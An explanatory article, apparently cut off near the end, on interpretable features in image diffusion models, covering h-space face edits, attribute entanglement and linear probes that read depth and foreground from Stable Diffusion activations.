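# Interpretable features and compositional concepts in image diffusion models

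## How diffusion models build images, and what counts as an interpretable feature

An image diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion made the method widely available in 2022, and researchers were already studying the internal workings of such networks that year. They want to know whether the numbers a network computes as it turns noise into a picture contain parts that a person can name, such as "smile", "red" or "in the background". They also want to know how the network combines those parts for a prompt such as "a red cube beside a blue sphere".

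### Adding noise and removing it

Training takes ordinary pictures and spoils them by a known amount. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give the usual recipe, which amounts to

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon .$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every entry), and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise at noise level $t$. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts $\varepsilon$ as closely as it can. (The same prediction, with its sign and scale changed, estimates the score, the gradient of the noisy picture's log-probability.)

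Rearranging the formula turns any noise prediction into a guess at the finished picture, which is the noisy image minus $\sigma_t$ times the predicted noise, all divided by $\alpha_t$. At high noise the guess is blurry, because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy image and the prediction with the smallest squared error is roughly their average. The sampling procedure therefore moves only part of the way towards the guess, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. Each repetition is called a denoising step.

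The number of steps varies a lot. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps, and Yamamoto and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28. Distilled models, which are trained further so that they can take larger steps, need between one and four. Papers also count in opposite directions. For Tinaz and colleagues, $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is the clean image, while "step 6" in the work of Yamamoto and colleagues is the sixth step away from noise, but "early" always refers to the noisy end of the process.

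### How the prompt enters

A trained network called a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each word supplies a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key determines how much weight the position gives each word, and the position then adds the weighted mix of values to its own activation. A position where a dog is forming can therefore give most of its weight to the word "dog".

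Prompts alone have a rather weak hold on the picture, so most systems add classifier-free guidance. At every step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon(z_t, c) + \omega\,[\varepsilon(z_t, c) - \varepsilon(z_t, \varnothing)].$$

Suppose one entry of the prediction is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 without it. With a guidance scale $\omega$ of 5, the sampler uses 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is well above both values.

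Guidance changes the effect of editing the network's activity during generation. If an edit shifts both predictions by the same amount $\delta$, the shift cancels inside the bracket and the final prediction moves by only $\delta$. Editing only the prompted pass moves it by $(1+\omega)\delta$, and adding the edit in the prompted pass while subtracting it in the other moves it by $(1+2\omega)\delta$. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, found that edits applied to both passes of Stable Diffusion XL inhibited each other, so they added each feature in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the unprompted one. An edit may therefore seem to do nothing because of guidance, so its failure is poor evidence that the feature is inert.

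### Two network designs

The older design is the U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image grid in stages, its narrow middle layer (the bottleneck) processes the whole scene on the coarsest grid, and its second half expands the grid again. Shortcuts carry detail directly from the first half to the second, bypassing the bottleneck. Transformer blocks at several depths contain the cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues count 11 of these blocks in SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL.

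The diffusion transformer (DiT) keeps one grid size throughout. It cuts the image into patches and treats each one as a token, and the tokens exchange information through attention. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, also treats the prompt as tokens. According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), it has 19 "double-stream" blocks, in which text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only through joint attention, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks that process all tokens together. At 512 × 512 pixels, it processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens.

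In a U-Net, the word vectors stay fixed while the image activations change. In FLUX.1, the word vectors also change from block to block, and information can pass in both directions between text and image. A researcher looking for "red" in FLUX.1 can therefore search both the word vectors and the image activations.

In both designs, these transformer blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Some studies analyze this total, and others analyze what a single block adds to it. A feature missing from one block's addition may still be in the total if an earlier block added it.

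### Three things called "latents"

Papers in this field use the word "latent" for several different objects. Most current models denoise a compressed version of the image, which an encoder produces from pixels and a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. This compressed image, written $z_0$ in these models, is called a latent. The random noise from which generation starts is also called a latent, and changing it while keeping the prompt fixed gives a different picture of the same subject. Many authors also use the word for the network's internal activations, which are the vectors its layers compute in making each noise prediction.

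Interpretability research focuses mostly on the activations, because they have no decoder to show what they contain. The compressed image has one, so it needs little interpretation.

### Features as directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes at one position of the image grid or for one word of the prompt. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on steering FLUX.1, reports 4,096 positions with 3,072 numbers each for a 1024 × 1024 image, or about 12.6 million numbers after one block at one step.

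The obvious way to look at so many numbers is to pick one entry of the vector, called a channel or unit, and plot its value at every position. The resulting grid, or feature map, sometimes has high values where something recognizable appears. But often the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so no single name fits it.

A unit is only one axis of the space, and the network's concepts need not line up with the axes. Most researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length one in the same space. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how strongly the activation points that way. A feature usually means a direction proposed to represent a single concept.

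The superposition hypothesis explains why single units would be polysemantic. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest example puts three features into a plane, as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If only the first feature is on, the activation is $v_1$. The reading along $v_1$ is 1, and the reading along each of the others is the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5. A rule that ignores negative readings therefore identifies the active feature and its strength exactly. When two features are on, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the rule still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are on, the vectors sum to zero and every reading is 0. Overlapping storage therefore works as long as few features are active at once.

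The example also produces polysemantic units. The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so anyone studying that unit alone would see it respond to three unrelated features.

If the superposition hypothesis holds, the way to separate overlapping features is to search for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at any position. Sparse autoencoders are secondary networks that do this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues call superposition the core assumption behind the method. For image models, both superposition and the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction remain assumptions. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* replaces the fixed direction with a learned curve, so the right change to an activation depends on how far the edit has already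 gone.

### Decodable, nameable, causal

"The model has a feature for red" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Information is **decodable** if a simple trained readout can recover it from the activations. Yamamoto and colleagues used a far more complex readout, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs to take in activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answer questions about the finished picture. Some questions concerned details that the prompt never mentioned, such as the color of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". At step 6 of 28, the readout answered better than a somewhat larger vision-language model that was given the network's current estimate of the finished picture, in which such details were often still blurred.

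Accuracy was consistently low when the readout received no activations, and also low when it received activations from a different picture, which rules out lucky guessing. The readout could already identify layout, lighting and viewpoint at step 6, and its accuracy on them improved little afterwards, while its accuracy on texture, clothing and color rose considerably by step 21. Because the readout is a language model large enough to do much of the extraction itself, its success shows that the information is present, but not that it lies along any simple direction.

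A feature is **nameable** if a short description captures what its strongest examples have in common. Nameability applies to one particular direction, and decodability does not guarantee it. For example, a readout for brightness might add up hundreds of channels, none of which has a describable meaning on its own.

A feature is **causal** if adding or removing it changes the image as its name predicts. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations during generation. Tinaz and colleagues point out that top examples and predicted object outlines establish only a correlation between a feature and the image, and that showing an effect requires an intervention.

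Their own experiments include features that pass one test and fail the next. They found features that mark where a given object will appear. At early steps, intervening on these features moved the object into a chosen quarter of the frame. At late steps, the object's position is already visible in the partly denoised image and thus easy to decode, but intervening on the features labeled for that object no longer moves it.

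Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often a language-model feature's name fails to match its effect. They described each sparse-autoencoder feature by the text that activates it and, separately, by how the output changes after an intervention. Where both descriptions were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of features. The share may differ in image models, but *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about diffusion transformers, that interpreting a feature does not establish whether it can control generation.

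Passing all three tests does not show that the unedited model uses a feature. If adding a "red" direction turns a cube red, the later layers evidently respond to that direction. But in an ordinary run on the prompt "a red cube", the model might produce the redness through another route while the feature activates as a by-product. The added vector might also be far larger than anything the network produces by itself. Removing the feature from an ordinary run gives better evidence, since the redness should fade if the model relies on it. However, a network with a backup route can lose a feature it normally relies on and show no change.

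The same difficulty applies to the steering results of Yamamoto and colleagues. They trained a small add-on to the image model's weights until their readout gave the desired answer. Averaged over eight attributes, the pictures changed as intended in 81% of cases at the loosest limit on overall image change, compared with 76% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. At the tightest limit, the figures were 41% and 17%. So the readout tracks something that affects the picture, but the altered model's behavior is only indirect evidence about how the original model makes a cube red.

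### The models under study

The earliest work was on faces and used U-Nets from around 2020 and 2021 that took no text prompts. Some work on combining concepts trains small networks from scratch. Most other research examines a few public text-to-image models.

| Model | Year released or published | Design | Studied by, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | U-Net | Tinaz and colleagues |
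| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | U-Net | Surkov and colleagues |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | U-Net, one to four steps | Surkov and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 schnell and dev | 2024 | DiT, separate text and image streams | Mazur and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | DiT, separate text and image streams | Yamamoto and colleagues |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 2024 | DiT, one step | Xu and colleagues |
| SANA and SANA-Sprint | 2025 | DiT; Sprint is the few-step version | Xu and colleagues |

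None of these is a leading image generator in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 took the top two places in a ranking based on blind user votes in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). OpenAI announced a successor on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published December 3, ranks that model above Google's Nano Banana 2.1. OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of these systems, so outside researchers cannot record their activations.

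Access is only part of the explanation. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Z-Image are newer than FLUX.1 and have downloadable versions, yet no study of their internals had been found by early December 2026. Papers from October and November 2026 still study FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both two years old. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a newer model that researchers can now study, a 5.6-billion-parameter relative of Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3. The company released its weights on October 15.

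## Directions in the U-Net bottleneck that change a face

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) describe *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* as the first attempt to find a space of meaningful edits inside a diffusion model without retraining it. Each of their main models generated one kind of picture, such as dogs, churches or the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ. These models took no text prompt, so the researchers had to intervene in the denoising itself to make a face smile.

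The experiments used DDIM, a sampling procedure that adds no new noise during sampling. Because DDIM is deterministic, it can also run backward, from a real photograph to the starting noise that regenerates it almost exactly. Earlier work had found that adjusting this noise to make the face smile, the easiest way to edit the photograph, distorts the picture or changes the wrong thing. Shifting the network's noise prediction at every step has very little effect, which follows from the arithmetic of the DDIM update.

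### Why a shifted prediction cancels itself

A DDIM step uses the noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ twice. It first computes the guess at the finished picture, $P_t$, and then adds predicted noise back at the next, slightly lower level:

$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}P_t + \sigma_{t-1}\hat\varepsilon, \qquad P_t = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\hat\varepsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

The prediction enters the two terms with opposite signs, so shifting it in both mostly cancels out. Suppose that in one step $\alpha$ rises from 0.600 to 0.613 while $\sigma$ falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Shifting the prediction by $\Delta$ changes the first term by −0.817$\Delta$ and the second by +0.790$\Delta$, for a net change of −0.027$\Delta$. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the shifted prediction in $P_t$ and kept the original one in the second term. In the example, this changes the result of the step by −0.817$\Delta$, about thirty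 times as much. They called this method the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

The cancellation applies within a single step, so small remainders that all point the same way can still add up over many steps. Classifier-free guidance, for example, changes the prediction in both terms and has a strong effect on the picture. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, later applied their edits to both terms and still changed faces as intended, so an edit doesn't depend on asymmetric sampling. Asymmetric sampling does amplify the edit, but increasing the edit strength gave results very similar to Asyrp's with half the computation, since Asyrp runs the network twice per step.

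### Moving the edit into the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues optimized a shift in the noise prediction to make one face smile, but even with asymmetric sampling, the same shift distorted other faces. They got better results when they applied shifts at the narrow middle layer of the U-Net instead.

For a face of 256 × 256 pixels, this layer has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, at every denoising step. The activations over all $T$ steps form an array of shape $T \times 512 \times 8 \times 8$, and h-space is the space of such arrays. An edit adds an offset at each edited step,

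$$h_t^{\text{edit}} = h_t + \gamma\,\Delta h_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The choice of layer was partly empirical. When they tried the others, the six earliest had hardly any visible effect, the two neighbors of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and the later ones produced severe artifacts.

The shift for "smiling" was trained using CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space. Training rewarded a shift for moving the image through that space in the direction from the caption "face" to the caption "smiling face", and penalized it for changing the picture more than necessary. In most experiments, a small added network computed the shift from the current bottleneck activations, so the shift could vary from face to face. The smile edit acted only in the first, noisier half of the process, from noise level 1,000 down to 513.

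They reported four properties of these shifts:

- They called h-space *homogeneous* because the same shift has the same effect on different images. The average of the shifts for 20 faces worked almost as well as the shift computed for each face.
- It is *linear* in that scaling the shift scales the change. A negative multiple removed the smile, although training had used only positive ones, and adding two shifts combined their effects. (Later work tested much harder combinations.)
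- It is *robust* in that a random vector as long as the smile shift left a realistic face with small changes. A random shift of the noise prediction wrecked the image.
- It is *consistent across steps* because one vector, averaged over all the edited steps, could replace the separate shift for each step with similar results.

The evidence for all four is mainly example pictures. The fit was looser for large changes, such as turning a face into a Pixar character, and the distance between the per-step shifts and their average grew as denoising went on. In a user study, 80 participants compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces and in 63% for Pixar and Neanderthal faces. This is good evidence for the quality of the edits, but it has little bearing on what the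 directions mean.

### Finding directions without naming them first

Kwon and colleagues had to supply a caption for every edit. Haas and colleagues instead used the internal activity of a model of CelebA faces to look for directions.

Their first method was principal component analysis. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and computed at each step the direction along which the activations varied most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. To edit a face, they added the component of a given rank at every step. Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length did little, and at larger scales they quickly ruined the image. (In the earlier study, random vectors at three times the length of the smile shift still gave realistic faces, so robustness evidently has limits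 that depend on the model and the scale.)

Principal components mostly changed the whole face. To find local changes, the team used the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each bottleneck number on each number in the noise prediction. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions in h-space that alter the predicted picture most. The matrix would have more than six billion entries for this model, so instead of computing it in full, the team repeatedly multiplied trial vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vectors converged on the strongest directions. Moving along these directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Directions computed from one face had similar effects on others.

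Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used a different Jacobian, $J = \partial h_t/\partial z_t$, which describes how the bottleneck responds to changes in the noisy image. They measured the size of a change $v$ to that image by the movement it causes in h-space:

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = v^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\,v .$$

In Riemannian geometry, this is a pullback metric, which measures distances in one space using ordinary distance in another. The bottleneck is most sensitive to the directions with the largest values. Direct edits of the noisy image can work along these directions. Editing along one of them at a single step changed age, gender or expression, whereas editing along random directions severely distorted the result.

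Directions applied at the start of denoising caused coarse changes, such as to age or species, while those applied later changed details such as facial expression. The leading directions of different images were most alike at the start. A direction taken from one image and adapted to another worked well at that stage, but less well after the first 40% of the noise levels.

### Age comes with glasses

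Haas and colleagues also built directions from labels. A classifier scored generated faces for an attribute, and the direction was the average activation of the highest-scoring faces minus that of the lowest-scoring ones. This let them check how much else changed along with the intended attribute. They edited 100 faces along each of five directions, used CLIP to score all five attributes, and repeated the experiment ten times.

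The glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, but changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. This is probably because people with glasses in the training data are more often old and male, so the difference between the two averages includes age and gender.

The remedy is to subtract from one direction its projection onto the other:

$$v_{1\perp2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2 .$$

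In a two-dimensional example, the glasses direction is (3, 1) and the age direction is (1, 1). Their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the age direction is 2, so the formula subtracts twice the age direction and leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with the age direction is zero. The result is less than half as long as the original glasses direction because most of that vector lay along the age direction. With several unwanted attributes, the same operation removes the component that lies in the space their directions span.

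| Direction | Change in its own attribute, before → after projection | Largest side effect before | Largest side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | gender, 0.31 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 → 0.38 | age, 0.68 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 → 0.59 | gender, 0.66 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.39 | age, 0.58 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 → 0.44 | gender, 0.66 | smile, 0.13 |

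After projection, all five directions had their largest effect on the attribute they were named for, up from two before. But the separation was incomplete, because the corrected glasses direction changed the hat score almost as much as the glasses score. Its effect on the hat score had been only 0.14 before projection. Two vectors at right angles in h-space can still affect the same part of the picture, because the later layers are not linear. CLIP's scores for different attributes also may not share a scale, and CLIP may associate glasses with age. It is therefore safer to compare the effect on one attribute before and after projection than to compare effects on different attributes.

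Directions found without labels also changed more than the intended attribute. In Park and colleagues' work, an edit that added a beard turned a woman into a man, which they attributed to the rarity of bearded women in the data. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a face-recognition network to measure the side effects of Asyrp's smile edit. The edit largely replaced the person's identity. The network's similarity score between the original and edited faces was 0.24, compared with 0.94 when the model reconstructed the face without an edit.

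### From editing smiles to representing smiling

Adding the direction found with CLIP causes many faces to smile. But the search was designed to find a shift with that effect, and would have returned one if any existed. The same procedure found shifts that turn celebrity portraits into Neanderthals and churches into factories, though the training data contained neither Neanderthals nor factories. It's more plausible that the later layers can produce a wide range of shapes, and that the optimization found inputs that produce these ones, than that the face model had a feature for Neanderthals. The smile direction may correspond to a feature the model learned, since the portraits do include smiles, but the success of the edit cannot establish that.

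Principal components are better evidence, because the method finds them without labels for attributes such as smiling. A component that changes the smile suggests that smiling accounts for much of the natural variation in the bottleneck. The names are the weak point, because researchers chose them by looking at the edited pictures. The portraits are cropped and aligned, so they differ mainly in pose, age, gender, expression, hair and lighting, and almost any strong direction will change at least one of these. When Haas and colleagues applied both of their unsupervised methods to models of churches and bedrooms, the directions still changed the images but were harder to interpret.

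In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained 256 directions for CelebA-HQ to have effects as distinguishable as possible. A second network could identify the direction from the images before and after the edit with 93% accuracy. Human assessors then gave each direction a 1 if its effect was smooth, consistent over eight examples and easy to interpret, and a 0 otherwise. The average was 0.28, so most of the directions had a distinct effect that wasn't smooth, consistent or easy to interpret by these criteria. The researchers had chosen more directions than they expected the data to contain, which lowers the average, but the result also shows that a figure of selected examples may not represent the full set.

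In an experiment closer to the model's ordinary behavior, Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step and kept the rest of the noise fixed. High-level content such as gender switched between the images, while the backgrounds stayed. Because the network had produced these activations itself, the result is good evidence that the bottleneck normally carries this content. However, the experiment swapped the whole array, so it doesn't isolate a direction for smiling. Subtracting a smile vector doesn't show whether the model normally uses such a direction either, because it removes a fixed amount regardless of how much "smile" the face had.

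The face studies support the view that the bottleneck of these models controls major facial attributes in a roughly additive way. They provide much weaker evidence that it holds a separate quantity for each English word.

### Open-domain models

H-space is less neatly organized in models trained on more varied images. Kwon and colleagues could edit images from a model trained on ImageNet, a dataset of a thousand kinds of object, but found that h-space was not organized by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations, so they had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. Park and colleagues found that the leading directions changed more from step to step in an ImageNet model than in a CelebA-HQ model, so the consistency reported for faces is partly due to the simplicity of faces.

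In Stable Diffusion 2.1, some directions caused abrupt rather than gradual changes. Edits at the first denoising step were drastic and unpredictable, except in landscapes without a main object. All the leading directions computed with the prompt "lion" made the image more lion-like, which suggests that the prompt largely determines which directions are strongest. Some edits also lost the subject's identity or altered the background.

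The bottleneck may also matter less in these models. *BK-SDM* (2023), a paper on making Stable Diffusion smaller, reports that deleting the entire middle stage of version 1.4, without retraining, made the pictures look no worse for many prompts. The FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose only from 13.05 to 15.60. Much of a picture's content can evidently reach the output without passing through the middle stage.

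The bottleneck of a text-to-image model still contains interpretable information. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) found that its raw activations varied greatly with the denoising step and the starting noise. They therefore used a distilled model, recorded only its first step, and compared prompts that shared the same noise. They also used the prompts to name differences in the activations, instead of naming them by looking at the pictures. For ten professions, they measured how far the activations moved when the prompt specified a woman or a man. For "pilot", the neutral prompt's activations were closer to those of the male prompt, and CLIP classified only 1.7% of the neutral prompt's pictures as women. For "teacher", the two distances were nearly equal, and 58% of the pictures were classified as women. For professions between these two, the gap between the distances was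 only loosely related to the share of women. Doctors had a larger gap than chefs, yet 45% of the doctors were classified as women, compared with 12% of the chefs.

### What later work kept

Researchers still often intervene at the U-Net bottleneck. *Training-Free Content Injection Using H-Space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) combines the bottleneck features of two images to carry the content of one into the other. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on asymmetric sampling. Researchers also continue to reuse directions across steps, and *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that directions taken from noised images stay aligned through the middle and late parts of sampling.

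There is still little theory to justify choosing the bottleneck for edits. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) offers a proof that repeated downsampling reduces random fluctuations, which would make the bottleneck a stable place for edits. The paper states that this result does not directly prove that meaning is concentrated there.

The assumption that one dense vector corresponds to one concept has changed the most. He et al. kept the bottleneck and the CLIP-based training but first encoded the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a method that has largely replaced the search for single directions. They then edited only the few dictionary entries most relevant to a concept. For smiles, the target attribute changed 4.5 times as much as the average of the others, compared with 3.2 times for Asyrp, and the identity score rose from 0.24 to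 0.57. For "big nose", the ratio was about 1 with either method, meaning the other attributes changed about as much as the nose on average.

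## Depth and foreground read from Stable Diffusion's activations

In the face studies, researchers started with an edit and then interpreted it. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, instead started with two properties of the finished picture and asked whether Stable Diffusion's activations already contain them. These properties were depth, the distance of each part of the scene from the viewer, and the division between the main object and its background. Stable Diffusion learned from flat pictures without depth labels, yet its output usually looks like a coherent three-dimensional scene. The network might only be imitating surface patterns, or its layers might compute something like a map of the scene.

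### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small readout trained on the activations of a frozen network. At each position of the image grid, the depth probe multiplies every channel of the activation $a$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat d = \operatorname{Interp}(w \cdot a).$$

Interp enlarges the coarse grid of predictions to the picture's 512 × 512 pixels. The foreground probe has two sets of weights, which give one score for "object" and one for "background", and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

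$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(\operatorname{Interp}(W a)).$$

Training changes only the probe's weights. In a layer with 1,280 channels, the depth probe has 1,280 weights and the foreground probe has 2,560. A probe applies the same weights at every position, one position at a time, so it can't compare a region with its surroundings or recognize a shape. If its output outlines the legs of a chair, the activations at those positions must already differ from those around them. The depth probe's weights form a direction in activation space, like the features described earlier, but the labels determine this direction.

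### Scores and controls

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 denoising steps. They removed sexual and violent images, visibly corrupted ones (about a tenth), those without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and those with no detectable main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 images to train the probes and 371 to test them.

Generated scenes have no real depth to measure, so the team used two other networks to label the finished pictures. TRACER outlines the objects most likely to catch a viewer's eye, and MiDaS estimates relative depth. The team trained a separate probe for each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers (the layers in which image positions exchange information) at each of the 15 steps.

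They measured foreground accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two regions divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They measured depth accuracy with the root mean squared error, which has no physical unit here because the depth is relative.

| Activations | Foreground (Dice), step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
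|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder that compresses the images | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The random network is the main control. If the architecture and a trained readout were enough to produce depth maps, its scores would be close to those of the trained network. The autoencoder is a second control, which tests whether the compressed image already contains depth in an easily readable form. Its activations gave a fair outline of the foreground once the image was clean, but very little information about depth at any step.

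Depth was easier to read outside the U-Net's bottleneck, whose activations make up h-space. Reading depth from the bottleneck's self-attention layer gave an error of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best layer on the 16 × 16 grid that follows it. Convolutional layers, which combine only neighboring positions, were generally worse than self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that depth requires information from the whole image.

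### Before the picture is visible

The probes' scores rose steeply over the first five steps and then hardly changed. At step 2, the foreground probe could outline the main object, although the decoded image still looked like noise to a person and TRACER found no object in it. In a picture of a hotel room, the depth probe showed the layout by step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded images until step 11.

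This comparison favors the probe. Each probe was trained on activations from its own step, whereas TRACER and MiDaS were built for clean pictures. The team also gave both models the noisy image rather than the network's current guess at the finished picture, which is much cleaner and comes from the same activations. The early depth map therefore shows that the network has extracted information that is hard to see in the noise, but not that the activations contain depth information missing from the guess.

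*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) tested this distinction in models that generate human movement from text. A fifth of the way through denoising, linear probes predicted the balance of the final motion and whether the body would leave the ground better than the usual baselines did. But when Ghorbani tuned a readout of the model's own guess as carefully as the probes, adding a layer's activations improved the score by at most 0.01. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the layers of one of the two model designs added about 0.08 to the share of variation explained. This advantage faded in later steps.

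The closest test for depth is on a video model, Wan 2.1. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes with a specialist depth estimator run on the model's guess at the finished video. After 10% of the steps, the probe's depth maps scored 15.5 decibels and the estimator's 11.6 (higher is better). The comparison is still uneven, because only the probe had trained on material from so early in the process. For color, which can be read from the guess without an estimator, the probe's advantage was gone by 16% of the steps. Depth accuracy leveled off somewhere between the 5th and 15th of 50 steps, while color accuracy kept improving.

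Early activations also contain details that the prompt leaves open, as the readout of Yamamoto and colleagues showed. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained small nonlinear probes on Stable Diffusion 2, two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and FLUX.1 dev. After 20% of the steps, the probes predicted the finished image's scores on automatic metrics. With Stable Diffusion 2, the team started five images per prompt and completed only the one that the probe ranked highest. The average score on one metric, ImageReward, rose from 0.49 to 1.59. Since all five images had the same prompt, the probe must have picked up differences between the images.

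### Moving the object

To find out whether the picture depends on what the probes read, Chen and colleagues used them to change the activations:

1. They took TRACER's outline of the main object in a finished picture and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically.
2. They started again from the same prompt and the same noise, paused the network at a self-attention layer, and measured the mismatch between the probe's reading and the shifted outline.
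3. Keeping the probe's weights fixed, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe read the shifted outline.
4. They put the adjusted activations back and let the network continue. They did this at the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net during the first five steps, and left the other ten steps alone.
5. They ran TRACER on the new picture and compared its outline with the shifted one.

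The gradient in the third step has a simple form. Leaving aside the enlargement to full size, the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the activation at one position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (p - y)\,(w_{\text{object}} - w_{\text{background}}),$$

where $p$ is the probe's current probability of "object" and $y$ is 1 inside the shifted outline and 0 outside it. Descending this gradient adds the "object" direction where the object should appear and subtracts it where the object used to be. (The optimizer rescales each channel separately, so the actual change only roughly follows this direction.)

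Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. A square object 326 pixels wide, with a target 105 pixels away both horizontally and vertically, would score 0.46 if it didn't move and 0.69 if it stopped 55 pixels short in both directions. The typical edit therefore scored about the same as moving the object halfway, although some of the shortfall could come from changes in the object's shape.

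For depth, the team shifted the whole depth map and edited the activations of all self-attention layers in the first three steps. The median error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without an edit. In a few hand-made examples, they copied an object's depth to another part of the map, and a second object appeared there. Increasing the second object's depth made it look farther away.

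Both experiments use an unedited picture as the baseline. A random edit of the same size would have been a useful second baseline, since any large disturbance may change the composition. Its absence is not a serious weakness, because a random edit would not be expected to move the object toward a randomly chosen position. As in the later work of Tinaz and colleagues, edits made late in denoising could not effectively move the object.

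### Does a probe find only what it was trained to find?

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels define, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody labeled. A probe trained on MiDaS's output yields a "depth" direction, but the network may be organized around something correlated with depth, such as sharpness or height in the frame.

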